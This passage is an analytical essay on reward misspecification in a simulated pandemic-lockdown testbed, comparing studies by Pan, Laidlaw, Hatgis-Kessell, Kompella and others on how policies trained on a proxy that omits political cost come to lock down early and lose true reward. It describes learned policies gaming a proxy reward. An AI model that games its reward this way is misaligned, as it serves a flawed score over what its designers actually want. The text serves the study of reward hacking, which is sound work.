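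If the reward also includes a political penalty for restrictions that come before the public can see a reason for them, plan A incurs it on all 30 days. If plan B never incurs it, because the hospital is visibly in trouble, plan B becomes the better plan once the penalty exceeds 3.02 ÷ 30, or about 0.10 a day. This is as much as the economic cost of a full lockdown, and nearly three times that of the stage 2 restrictions the penalty applies to.

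The threshold depends on how the political term works. Plan B lasts 20 days but the overflow lasts only 10, so the public might also object to the other 10 days. Plan A would then have 20 more days of objection than plan B, and if each carries the same charge, the threshold rises to about 0.15. If the charge for those days is instead proportional to the stage, a day at stage 4 carries twice the charge of a day at stage 2, and plan A remains better until its own charge passes about 0.30 a day. These charges are illustrative, since the 2020 reward has no political term and the testbed's term may be on a different scale. But they show that the choice between plans can depend on details that a phrase such as "political cost" leaves unspecified.

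A program trained without the political term would choose plan A whatever the charge was. If the charge is 0.05, plan A is still the right choice, and the omission does no harm. If the charge is 0.5, the omission harms the town badly, at least under a true reward that treats closing the school too soon as worse than leaving patients without a hospital place. People can reasonably reject that ranking.

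Underweighting health doesn't reverse the ranking of plans A and B. Even if patients over capacity carried no penalty, plan B's total penalty would be 2.16, almost twice plan A's. But a proxy that underweights health enough can favor a third option, doing nothing. Suppose an unrestricted epidemic puts 20 patients over capacity for 10 days. At the correct weight of 0.04, those 200 patient-days add up to a penalty of 8, which makes doing nothing by far the worst plan. Doing nothing beats plan A only when the weight falls below 1.14 ÷ 200, or about 0.006. That is roughly a seventh of the correct weight, so plan A would still rank first if the designer set the weight at half or even a quarter of its correct value.

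Misweighting is often harmless, perhaps partly because an error in the weights changes the ranking of plans only if it is large enough to move a bad plan above a good one. When the plans are far apart, that takes a large error. When a term is missing, the error is as large as the whole term, and the designer can't assume that this is too small to matter because they have never estimated it.

### When a score counts as a proxy

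None of this explains why a sensible designer would write a reward that goes so wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues offer an answer, based on what makes a score look like a good proxy in the first place. In their definition, a reward R̃ is an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R, with respect to a base policy, if

E[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] = r, with r > 0

E averages over the situations and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits each. J(π_base, R̃) is the base policy's average proxy reward, so the first bracket measures how much better or worse than usual a day is according to the proxy. The second bracket does the same for the true reward. Dividing by the standard deviations, σ_R̃ and σ_R, puts both on the same scale. The result is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two rewards always rise and fall together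 in a fixed proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy. It doesn't depend on the proxy's units, and it barely constrains the proxy in situations that the base policy rarely visits. In situations that the base policy never visits, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount.

Laidlaw and colleagues then call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a weaker standard and call a reward misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. Every hackable proxy is also misspecified, because the best policy is at least as good as the base policy. The reverse doesn't hold, because a lockdown policy could fall well short of the best possible one and still improve on what governments did.

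### How a correlated proxy misleads

Governments have tended to tighten restrictions once hospitals fill up, so their records include few days with strict rules and empty hospitals. Political cost hardly ever matters in these records, so a reward that leaves it out looks fine to a designer who consults them.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the town has only three kinds of day, the reward uses the 2020 weights, and early restrictions carry a political penalty of 0.2. The last two columns show how 100 days might be divided among the three kinds under a base policy and under a policy trained on the proxy.

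| Kind of day | Proxy cost | True cost | Base policy | Proxy-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town open, hospital has room | 0 | 0 | 50 days | 10 days |
| Stage 4, five patients over capacity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 48 days | 0 days |
| Stage 2, hospital almost empty | 0.035 | 0.235 | 2 days | 90 days |

Across the base policy's days, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.98, so anyone checking the proxy against past behaviour would be satisfied with it. The two rewards disagree on only two days in a hundred, and those days have little effect on the correlation.

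The learning program gets different data during training, from which it learns that early restrictions add little to the proxy cost and prevent the high-cost days on which the hospital overflows. As a result, nearly all of its days are of the one kind where the proxy is wrong. Its average proxy cost is 0.03 a day, compared with 0.14 for the base policy, but its average true cost is 0.21, compared with 0.15. It does much better than the base policy on the proxy and worse on the true reward, so it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

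The program searches for days with a low proxy cost. A day can have a low proxy cost because it is a good day or because the proxy is missing something. The base policy has already found many of the good days, so even without bad luck, much of the remaining improvement is likely to come from days that the proxy gets wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if the average squared difference between the two rewards, over the base policy's days, is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the example, the rewards differ by 0.2 on 2 percent of days and agree on the rest, so the average squared difference is 0.0008. This is about 3.6 percent of the variance, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.96. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out large errors on rare days. Such errors can give the same average as a tiny error on every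 day, but the consequences are very different for a policy that can change how often the rare days occur.

Even a much higher political charge would be hard to detect from the correlation. Raising the charge fivefold, to 1.0 a day, still leaves a correlation of about 0.70 under the base policy, which most people would call strong. The proxy-trained policy then has a true cost of 0.93 a day, more than five times that of the base policy.

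It might seem that the experimenter could catch the problem by computing the correlation again after training. But in the example, the proxy-trained policy visits only two kinds of day, and on those days the two rewards rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation is 1. The calculation subtracts each reward's average first, so it cannot register that the average itself has become worse. A positive correlation after training, which Pan and colleagues in fact observed in the pandemic town, is no evidence that the policy is sound. (They correlated total rewards across 30 simulated runs, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares individual steps, so the two groups' coefficients are not directly comparable either.)

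The same proxy can look almost perfect or clearly flawed depending on the base policy, and a single value of r doesn't show this. Suppose a more cautious base policy spent 30 days in every 100 on early restrictions, with 20 days of overflow and 50 open days. With the original charge of 0.2, the correlation would drop from 0.98 to about 0.74, and a designer who plotted the two rewards would see a large cluster of days where they disagree.

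The base policy that Laidlaw and colleagues use for the town is less tidy than the one in the example. Some of the strategies it imitates go straight to stage 4 once ten people are infected, when the hospital is likely to be almost empty. If the political term works as Pan and colleagues describe it, it should penalize the base policy a fair amount. The base policy is therefore a less demanding standard than "what the public would accept", and a policy that does worse has probably done more than lock the town down a few days early.

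## Training on the original reward and comparing with fixed rules

A policy trained on a proxy may do badly in the simulated town for reasons other than the proxy. Training may have stopped too early, or the infection test results may contain too little information for any policy to do well. An experimenter can check for these problems by first training a policy on the reward the designers intended and comparing it with sensible alternatives. Kompella and colleagues did this in 2020 with their own reward, which penalizes hospital overflow, restrictions and changes of stage. That reward was the whole goal, since nobody had yet written a second score for the town.

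### The learning algorithm

They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. It trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total reward from today onwards if the government takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. Without a critic, judging whether closing the school was worthwhile would require simulating the weeks that follow.

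The critic improves by comparing its estimates from one day to the next. Suppose it estimates the value of raising the stage at −2.00. The government raises the stage, the day's reward is −0.07, and the critic estimates the value of the next day's situation at −1.80. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new estimate for raising the stage is −0.07 − 0.99 × 1.80, or about −1.85. The first estimate was too low, so the algorithm moves it towards −1.85. Over many simulated days, these updates carry the penalty for a full hospital into the estimates for the earlier decisions that filled it.

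The word "soft" refers to a bonus for acting randomly. The actor maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the actor's choice. It is 0 if the actor always picks the same action and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. The bonus keeps the actor trying alternatives instead of settling on the first plan that works. Kompella and colleagues set its weight, α, to 0.01, so it is worth at most 0.011 a day, slightly less than the penalty for a day at stage 1.

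With such a small α, the actor still strongly favours the action with the highest estimated return. The algorithm pushes each action's probability towards a value proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the critic's estimate for that action. If the estimates are −1.00 for raising the stage, −1.02 for keeping it and −1.05 for lowering it, the probabilities are about 88 percent, 12 percent and less than 1 percent.

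Haarnoja and colleagues designed the algorithm for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapted it to short lists of actions, like the government's three. Kompella and colleagues used a discrete version, though they cite only the original paper for it.

### A few hundred epidemics

Each training episode lasted 120 simulated days. Training ran for roughly a million steps and took about four hours to converge on one processor core. The paper doesn't define a training step. If a step were a simulated day, the simulation alone would take about a week at the reported speed. If a step were a simulated hour, a million steps would take about seven hours, which is compatible with convergence after four. In that case, the program would have learned from only about 350 simulated epidemics.

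Soft actor-critic suits a slow simulator because it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas several other common algorithms need new simulation for every update. For the journal version, Capobianco and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used larger networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The original networks had 128 units per layer. (The text of the 2020 paper gives them two layers and its table gives them one hidden layer, which may be the same design counted differently.)

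### What the critic knows and the actor doesn't

During training, the critic received the true number of people in each state of the disease, while the actor received only the test summary. Both also received the current stage. The government needs only the actor after training, so the finished policy doesn't depend on information that a real government would lack.

Giving the critic the true infection counts can speed up learning. Ten known infections might mean 20 real ones or 60, and a critic limited to test results has to give both situations the same value. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove for linear critics that knowing the true state removes the errors caused by this ambiguity. But their critic also receives the information the actor uses, while the PandemicSimulator critic, according to the papers'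 tables, receives only the true counts and the stage. Lambrechts and colleagues note that earlier work had found biased updates in methods of this kind, so the true counts may have helped the 2020 policy learn faster but also slightly biased its updates.

As the papers describe it, the actor also has no memory. It decides from a single day's summary, so it can't check whether cases are higher than last week. The other counts in the summary partly make up for this. For example, ten infected people and no recoveries suggest the start of an epidemic, while ten infected and 300 recoveries suggest the end of one.

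### The rules it had to beat

Kompella and colleagues wrote three simple rules for comparison. All of them keep the town at stage 0 until ten people are infected, jump to stage 4 for 30 days and then reopen. They differ only in how fast they reopen. The last column applies the 2020 reward's penalties for restrictions and stage changes, without discounting:

| Rule | Reopening after stage 4 | Days of restrictions | Penalty, excluding hospital overflow |
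|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Straight to stage 0 | 30 | 3.16 |
| Fast | 5 days each at stages 3, 2 and 1 | 45 | 3.72 |
| Gradual | 10 days each at stages 3, 2 and 1 | 60 | 4.29 |

Kompella and colleagues ran each rule 30 times with fixed random seeds. The gradual rule had the lowest mortality, because slower reopening made the waves of infection longer but lower. A second wave still began as soon as the town returned to stage 0, but the researchers report that the hospital stayed within capacity.

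The gradual rule is thus the best of the three at preventing deaths, but it may not earn the highest reward. Its restrictions lower the reward by 1.13 more than those of the immediate rule. The reward also falls by 0.04 per day for each patient over capacity, so the gradual rule has to prevent at least 28 more patient-days of overflow than the immediate rule to make up the difference. It may well do so, but the journal version's comparison of the three rules plots infections, overflow and deaths, not the reward.

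The other two benchmarks approximate what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic. Custode and Iacca (2022) reran both in *Interpretable AI for policy-making in pandemics*. They describe the Swedish version as three days without restrictions followed by stage 1 for the rest of the run. The Italian version rises step by step to stage 4, then returns to stage 2. Each country has its own definition of the stages. Italy's stage 2, for example, closes the school but doesn't require masks.

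The Italian policy led to fewer deaths than the Swedish one, and the epidemic lasted only slightly longer. Kompella and colleagues caution that this comparison ignores the economic cost. The 2020 paper calls Sweden's approach generally unrestrictive, yet its table gives the Swedish stage 1 a distancing value of 0.7, the same as in the standard stage 4. In the journal version the value is 0.002, which is almost no distancing. The 0.7 looks like a mistake, perhaps only in the table, but anyone using the Swedish policy as a benchmark should check the code.

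### What the learned policy did

Kompella and colleagues compared the learned policy with the gradual rule over 30 random starting conditions, and it was better on every measure they plotted. In the journal version, which reports the same result, the measures are the infection peak, hospital overflow, deaths and total reward. (Since the learned policy did better on overflow, the gradual rule must have exceeded the hospital's capacity in at least some runs, despite the description above.)

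The learned policy also adapted to each epidemic. It took a different path through the stages in each of the three plotted runs, whereas the gradual rule always follows the same timetable once ten people are infected. Around day 40, the learned policy briefly switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4. It then waited at stage 2 before reopening the school, which kept the second wave under control.

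The retrained policy in the journal version behaved a little differently, switching between stages 2 and 3 around day 40 and waiting at stage 2 or 3 before the school reopened. Neither paper establishes whether the wait is related to schools. Moving from stage 2 to stage 1 also lifts several other restrictions, so the policy may be delaying any of them. Adding a stage that reopens only the school could test this.

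Frequent changes of stage would be hard to carry out in a real town, so the researchers also tested policies that made decisions less often. In the original experiments, deciding every three days worked well, and deciding every seven days lost a little reward. In the journal version, both did as well as deciding daily. This is somewhat surprising, because a policy that moves one stage a week needs at least 21 days after leaving stage 0 to reach stage 4, and infections in an unrestricted town peak around day 25. The policy probably didn't need to reach stage 4 quickly, or at all.

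The policy also worked well in a town of 10,000 people without further training. Kompella and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore train policies quickly in small towns and use them in large cities. But their larger town has the same kinds of locations and the same disease, so the test changed little besides the town's size.

These results don't show that the policy would be good for a real town. The researchers scored it with the same reward they had trained it on, so a high score doesn't measure anything the reward leaves out. Deaths and the infection peak are better evidence because the reward doesn't penalize them directly, but they come from the same simulator and don't measure harms it doesn't represent. Kompella and colleagues call the paper a proof of concept. Stone writes in the Sony AI article that the true measure would be how well the policies perform in the real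 world, which the team had no way to test.

The 30 runs show how much a policy's results depend on chance during an epidemic, but not how much they depend on chance during training. The papers don't report how many policies the researchers trained, or whether a second training run would have produced one as good.

### A simpler policy with a higher score

The comparison is also weak evidence of how close the learned policy came to the best possible one. The hand-written rules were not tuned (the threshold of ten infections and the 30 days of lockdown are round numbers), whereas the learned policy was trained on hundreds of epidemics.

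Custode and Iacca's results suggest that this matters a great deal. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for decision trees, which are short lists of yes-or-no questions, and trained each tree's choice of stage by reinforcement learning. Their best tree asks only two questions:

- Have more than 90 percent of residents never been infected? If not, go to stage 2.
- If so, are there any known infections? If there are, go to stage 3. Otherwise, go to stage 0.

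The tree scored −1.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Kompella and colleagues' policy scored about −5. Custode and Iacca estimated that score from the 2020 plots because neither the trained model nor its exact results were public. The tree also beat all three hand-written rules and the Swedish and Italian policies.

The two scores aren't directly comparable. Custode and Iacca left out the penalty for stage changes, and their formula penalizes each stage about 28 percent less than the 2020 formula. Their tree can also jump straight to any stage. But these differences explain only part of the gap. Under their formula, a score of −1.11 is equivalent to 24 days at stage 3 with no hospital overflow. The 2020 formula would give those days a penalty of 1.56, plus 0.12 for going up to stage 3 and back once, so the total would still be only about a third of 5. Picking the best of ten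 training runs doesn't explain the gap either, since even the worst of the ten averaged −2.43.

More simulation probably helped. Each of Custode and Iacca's runs used about 22,500 simulated epidemics (45 trees over 50 generations, with ten epidemics per tree). Stamping out the disease before it spreads also seems to be a good strategy in this town, and a tree that can go directly to stage 3 is well suited to that.

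Anyone repeating the control should tune the fixed rules before comparing them with a learned policy, for example by trying lockdowns that begin at one, five and ten infections. Otherwise a mediocre learned policy can look good because the fixed rules are poor.

The tree's rules also suggest a problem with the reward. They close the school and ban gatherings at the first known infection, when the hospital is probably empty. The 2020 reward has no political term, so it does not favor waiting.

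### The control once political cost counts

For the same reason, the 2020 experiment can't serve as the control for the alignment testbed, where the true reward includes political cost. Laidlaw and colleagues provided a control by training policies directly on that reward. These policies had a median score of −2.65 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.83, while the base policy scored −12.26. (These scores can't be compared with Custode and Iacca's, which use a different reward.) The government can therefore do far better than the base policy with its limited observations and actions, even when early restrictions carry a political penalty. If a proxy-trained policy scores below −12.26, the reason can't be that the town is too hard to govern.

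Training on the true reward may not find the best policy, so it gives only an estimate of the upper bound on performance, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. In another of their test environments, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, policies trained on the true reward scored 8.54, while those trained on a proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy scored 9.17. The best possible lockdown policy may likewise score well above −2.65.

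## What policies trained on the proxy did

Policies trained on the proxy that omits political cost kept illness low and restrictions light, but their true reward fell. Pan and colleagues first reported this in 2022, after training policies of many sizes to see when true reward began to fall. Laidlaw and colleagues later trained policies of a single size and measured how far their true reward fell below that of a base policy.

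### Bigger networks, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues trained their lockdown policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO runs the current policy through a batch of simulated epidemics and compares the total reward following each decision with the total a critic network predicted. The difference is called the advantage. Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of −2.0 from today onwards, the policy raises the lockdown stage, and the actual total is −1.5. The advantage is +0.5, so PPO makes the policy more likely to raise the stage in similar situations.

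A few lucky epidemics could push the policy too far in one direction, so PPO limits how much it gains from each update. It maximizes

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and ε is a small number, often 0.2. If the old policy raised the stage with probability 0.30, the update gains nothing from pushing that probability above 0.36. PPO then throws the batch away and simulates a new one, which makes it much hungrier for data than soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Kompella and colleagues used. With Laidlaw and colleagues' settings, 260 batches of 3,860 simulated days come to about 5,200 epidemics.

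Pan and colleagues trained each policy on a proxy and then scored it on the true reward. They varied the width and depth of the networks, keeping the actor and the critic the same size. Depending on the test environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

Training on the proxy that gave too little weight to health did no harm. With the proxy that ignored political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. This shift happened abruptly at a certain network size, and "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" calls it a phase transition.

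The same pattern appeared, more loosely, in their other environments. Across all nine proxies they tested, one of the four misweighted ones lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a misspecified scope. That is a small sample of proxies that the researchers picked themselves. The harmless result for health also applies only to the weight they chose, which they don't state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later built a lockdown proxy with a penalty for critical cases 20 times too low, and treated it as a reward in need of repair. (Their wording also supports the inference that the testbed's "infection" term counts critically ill patients.)

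### What the larger networks learned

Pan and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller policy, both trained on a reward that omitted political cost. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier, which led to the other differences in behavior.

The larger policy raises the stage at the start of an epidemic, when only a few tests have come back positive and the intensive care unit is almost empty. Contacts fall while few people are infectious, which keeps the outbreak small. If infections double every four days, a government that acts eight days sooner faces a quarter as many. Few residents then become critically ill and the town doesn't need strict rules for long, so average intensive-care use and the average stage both stay low.

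The smaller policy reaches its strictest stage only after the disease has spread widely, when many of the next patients are already infected. It ends up with more people in intensive care and more restrictions on average.

The larger policy scores higher on the proxy because it improves both health and the economy. But its strictest stage comes when intensive-care use is low, so residents see no obvious reason for the tough rules. The true reward penalizes this. The larger policy isn't stricter overall, and someone who looked only at its averages would probably think it was excellent.

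Pan and colleagues don't test why a larger network would act earlier. The early signs of an epidemic may be too faint for a small network to respond to. The size of the observation may also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put it at 312 numbers, whereas the 2020 policy received a handful of counts from a single day. The longer observation probably includes some history, and a larger network may be better at picking out a trend. But early lockdown doesn't require a large network, since Custode and Iacca's two-question decision tree also acts at the first known infection.

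### More testing

Pan and colleagues made policies more capable by enlarging their networks and also by raising the share of the population tested at random, which gives the policy more accurate information about the epidemic. With more testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

If political cost is the only difference between the two rewards, it must have risen. This fits the idea that a better-informed policy notices the outbreak and locks down sooner. It's weaker evidence than the result for network size, because the effect was small and the researchers don't report whether the policies with more test data tightened restrictions earlier. More testing also slows the epidemic directly, and it is a little odd that neither this nor the better information raised the proxy reward.

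### Measuring the loss against a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used their base policy to determine whether policies trained on the proxy did worse than what a government would have done anyway. A fall in true reward as networks grow isn't enough to establish this.

The base policy was built by behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded decisions. The recordings came from strategies that Kompella and colleagues had used for comparison in 2020, both hand-written ones and approximations of what real governments did. At each recorded step, the network takes the situation as input and learns to predict whether the strategy raised, lowered or kept the stage, without using rewards. Where the strategies disagree, the network learns to choose each action some of the time. For example, the Swedish strategy stays at stage 1 while infections rise, when a hand-written rule in the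 same position would already be moving toward stage 4. The base policy is therefore a blend that no single government followed.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network with two layers of 128 units on the proxy, starting from a copy of the base policy. In the tomato-watering grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw reward hacking only when training began from random weights. But in the pandemic town, training on the proxy led the policy away from the acceptable behavior it started with.

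| Policy | True reward (median) | Standard deviation over five training runs | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Base policy | −12.26 | 0.00 | 0.064 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 | 6.86 | 0.154 |

The last column assumes each score is a plain sum over a 192-day run, the length Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for the town. The base policy has no spread because it is one fixed policy.

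The policy trained on the true reward scored 9.61 above the base policy, and the one trained on the proxy scored 17.31 below it. The loss from omitting one term was therefore almost twice the gain from training on the true reward. On the scale Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for their charts, where the base policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, the proxy-trained policy would score −1.8.

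These figures also put a lower limit on the trained policy's political cost. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, the proxy is the true reward without its political penalty, so the base policy's proxy score is at least as high as its true score of −12.26. The trained policy started as a copy of the base policy and was trained to raise its proxy score. If that score ended no lower than it began, it was also at least −12.26, and political cost accounts for at least 17.31 of the policy's total loss, or nearly 60 percent. Averaged over the run, that is about 0.09 a day, close to the daily economic cost of a full lockdown.

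The result seems solid for this setup. The five policies had a median score of −29.57 with a standard deviation of 6.86, so at most one could have matched the base policy, and only barely. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies with penalties for departing from the base policy. One kind of penalty didn't prevent the damage at its weakest setting, where three groups of five runs had median scores between about −21 and −34. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cut the training to 100 batches, or about 2,000 epidemics, and report that optimizing the proxy still consistently led to reward hacking.

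However, Laidlaw and colleagues say they adjusted the training settings mainly to make sure that the policies optimized the proxy properly and that reward hacking occurred. This is reasonable, because they wanted to test ways of preventing it. The −29.57 therefore shows what can happen when a policy optimizes this proxy well, not how often an ordinary designer would run into reward hacking or how bad it would typically be.

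### How closely the two rewards stayed correlated

Pan and colleagues checked whether such proxies were a bad match for the true reward from the start. They compared two versions of each policy, one saved before training was 1 percent complete and one saved when its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and correlated total proxy reward with total true reward. In the pandemic town, the correlation was positive for both versions. Across their environments, the correlation was generally lower for the trained version but still high, and it was negative for only one proxy, the traffic reward that replaces commute time with average speed.

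A high correlation across runs is compatible with a large loss. Write P for a run's total proxy reward and C for its political cost, so that the true reward is P − C. If C varies independently of P from run to run, the correlation between the two rewards is

1 / √( 1 + (σ_C / σ_P)² )

where σ_C and σ_P are the standard deviations of C and P across runs. A correlation of 0.9 then means only that political cost varies about half as much as the proxy reward does. The average political cost doesn't appear in the formula, however large it is.

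The formula also suggests why the correlation might fall during training. Under an untrained policy, some epidemics are disastrous and others are mild, so P varies widely. A trained policy keeps most epidemics under control, so P varies less and the variation in C matters more. If so, the correlation would fall partly because the policy had become better at controlling epidemics.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two rewards on individual steps instead of whole runs. The rewards correlated on the steps that the base policy visits, but they say this correlation breaks down once a policy optimizes the proxy. In their plots, the hacking policies usually reach situations with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, which the base policy was very unlikely to reach. For someone monitoring a policy, this is more informative than a correlation across runs because it shows where the two rewards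 diverge. A real government could not run either check, because both require the true reward.

### Early lockdown or lasting lockdown?

Pan and colleagues describe a proxy-trained policy that tightens restrictions early and has a low average stage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead write that the policy "keeps high lockdown restrictions even at low infection rates". Locking down early and failing to reopen are different problems that would need different corrections.

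The two descriptions could still refer to the same behavior. If a government tightens early and the outbreak stays small as a result, restrictions will be high while infections are low, at least for a while. The word "keeps" suggests something longer, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give only this brief summary, with no record of the stages from day to day. A few measurements would tell the two apart:

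| Measurement | Early lockdown | Lasting lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| First tightening | Earlier than the base policy's | Could be at the same time |
| Average stage over the run | Low | High |
| Stage after infections have fallen | Drops soon | Stays high |

The published scores don't show whether the proxy-trained policy spent most of the run at stage 2 or 3, or locked down briefly and reopened. By the argument above, its proxy loss should be no more than 12.26, or 0.064 a day. If the stage term still has its 2020 shape, holding the town at stage 4 throughout would add 0.1 a day to the loss, so the scores rule that out. Holding it at stage 3 throughout would add 0.065 a day, which is almost exactly at the limit.

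The size of the loss also depends on what the political term penalizes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in their 2026 work on specifying rewards without running the simulator, describe true rewards for the town in plain language. They warn in one description against raising the stage while infections are low, and say in another that adding restrictions feels much more burdensome to people who see no immediate threat. Both descriptions concern tightening, so a government that tightened once and then stayed at stage 4 would be penalized only on the way up. If the older testbed's term works the same way, lasting lockdown alone can't explain the size of the loss. Either the first few steps up would have to carry a very large penalty, or the policy would have to keep relaxing and tightening again while infections are low. The latter would be a third kind of behavior, which none of the published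 descriptions mention.

The policies may also differ because the experiments do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they use the same environments and configurations as both earlier papers, apart from a new grid world layout, which would mean the pandemic reward didn't change. But this can't be exactly right for every environment, because in the insulin simulator Pan and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse. It would therefore be unwise to assume the pandemic town is the same without comparing the code.

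Run lengths also differed. Pan and colleagues used 200 steps when they later assembled a set of policies for testing detectors, while the 2025 experiments used 192. The 2025 policies also started as copies of the base policy, which imitates rules that hold stage 4 for 30 days, so they might have kept some of that behavior.

My best guess would be early lockdown in 2022 and something stricter or longer-lasting afterwards, but the evidence for the second half is thin.

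### How sharp is the transition?

Experiments by several groups now support the finding that leaving out political cost causes harm. Evidence for the phase transition comes only from the 2022 experiment, because Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size for the town and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues copied it.

Pan and colleagues mark the transition with a dashed line on a plot of reward against network size. They call the shift sudden but give no numerical test for suddenness, and they don't state how many policies they trained at each size. Their set of policies for testing detectors gives some idea of the scale. It includes 13 from the pandemic town, six of which they label problematic. If those 13 were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range of sizes, each network would have about 1.8 times as many parameters as the one before. A decline that took place over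 a doubling in size would then look like a sudden drop on the plot.

The set can't show whether there is a gap between good and bad policies either. One of the researchers labeled each policy by comparing its true reward with the others', and they left out the ambiguous cases, which probably included any policies with intermediate scores.

Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the scores of five policies with the same network size and proxy had a standard deviation of 6.86. Two such policies would typically differ by around 10, more than half the gap between the base policy and the proxy-trained one. If the 2022 results vary as much and include only one policy per size, a large drop from one size to the next could easily be due to chance. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if every policy above a certain size scored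 badly and every policy below it scored well.

Pan and colleagues took their training settings from existing code where they could, except for the learning rate and the network size. They don't state whether they used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network, for all sizes. If they tuned it separately for each size, some of the apparent effect of size could also come from better training.

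The change in behavior is better evidence of a real shift than the plot of rewards, because tightening restrictions earlier explains both the higher proxy reward and the lower true reward. But the comparison covers only one larger policy and one smaller one, so it doesn't show whether policies of intermediate size tighten at intermediate times, as they would if the change were gradual.

The later results are at least consistent with an effect of network size. Pan and colleagues chose a network with two layers of 16 units as their example of a policy that people could trust. Laidlaw and colleagues' network, which did badly, has two layers of 128 units and roughly 11 times as many parameters, if both networks take in the same 312 numbers. Training both sizes and a few in between on the same proxy, with five or more runs each, would test the transition directly. This would take fairly little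 computing, since even the larger network is tiny by current standards and simulating the town probably takes most of the time.

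## Deciding whether early lockdown counts as reward hacking

The larger policy, which Pan and colleagues classed as misaligned, did better than the smaller one by the usual measures of a pandemic response, with fewer patients in intensive care and lighter restrictions on average. Its true reward was lower only because of the political term. Someone who thinks early lockdown is good government could remove that term and call the policy a success.

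Pan and colleagues are firmer in some places than in others about whether early lockdown counts as reward hacking. Their table of results has a "Yes" for the policy in a column headed "Misalign?", but according to the caption this means only that the true reward dropped. They measured that drop, but they are conjecturing about how real people would react when they write in the text that early restrictions "may however be politically costly".

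### The case for the label

Pan and colleagues offer no data of their own for the claim that early restrictions may cause public unrest. They cite a 2021 article on the political economy of the pandemic by the economists Peter Boettke and Benjamin Powell.

A defender of the label could add that a government needs public consent to act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that controlling the virus depended on people understanding the risk and acting accordingly. If a government closes schools before anyone knows a sick person, people may be less willing to listen a month later, when hospitals are filling up.

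The simulator can't represent lockdowns eroding compliance. Its residents follow the rules 99 percent of the time, no matter how often the government has locked them down or how little reason they could see for it. Political cost is only a term in the true reward and never causes extra infections. That is a good reason to include the term, since nothing else in the simulation rewards the program for preserving public consent. Fixed compliance also means that the larger policy's health results depend on a level of obedience that its own behavior might have undermined in a real town.

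Calling early lockdown reward hacking can also be defended on non-political grounds. If critics can rewrite the true reward after seeing the policy, no experiment of this kind can show reward hacking, because someone can always write a reward that gives the policy a high score. For this purpose, the political term only has to represent something the designers want and left out of the proxy, even if it is wrong about real populations.

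That seems correct, but it supports conclusions about what learning programs do with incomplete rewards, not the conclusion that locking down early is bad policy. The word "misaligned" makes it easy to infer the second from the first.

### The case for acting early

Official reviews have mostly criticized governments for acting too late rather than too early. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". It found that by 13 March 2020 the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions, including self-isolation and social distancing, on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that, according to modelling, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

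It also found that introducing the advisory restrictions sooner, when there were fewer cases, might have shortened the mandatory lockdown or made it unnecessary. Similarly, it concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened or prevented the national lockdown of 5 November. In Scotland, quick and stringent local measures slowed the growth in cases, and the country avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

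This is very close to how the larger policy achieved its results.

The figure of 23,000 drew several objections. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticized the inquiry for writing in its executive summary that modelling had "established" a 48 percent reduction in deaths, which overstated the certainty of a model's output. The regulator also found that the figure described a different scenario from an earlier lockdown alone. According to Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist whose evidence the inquiry used, the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

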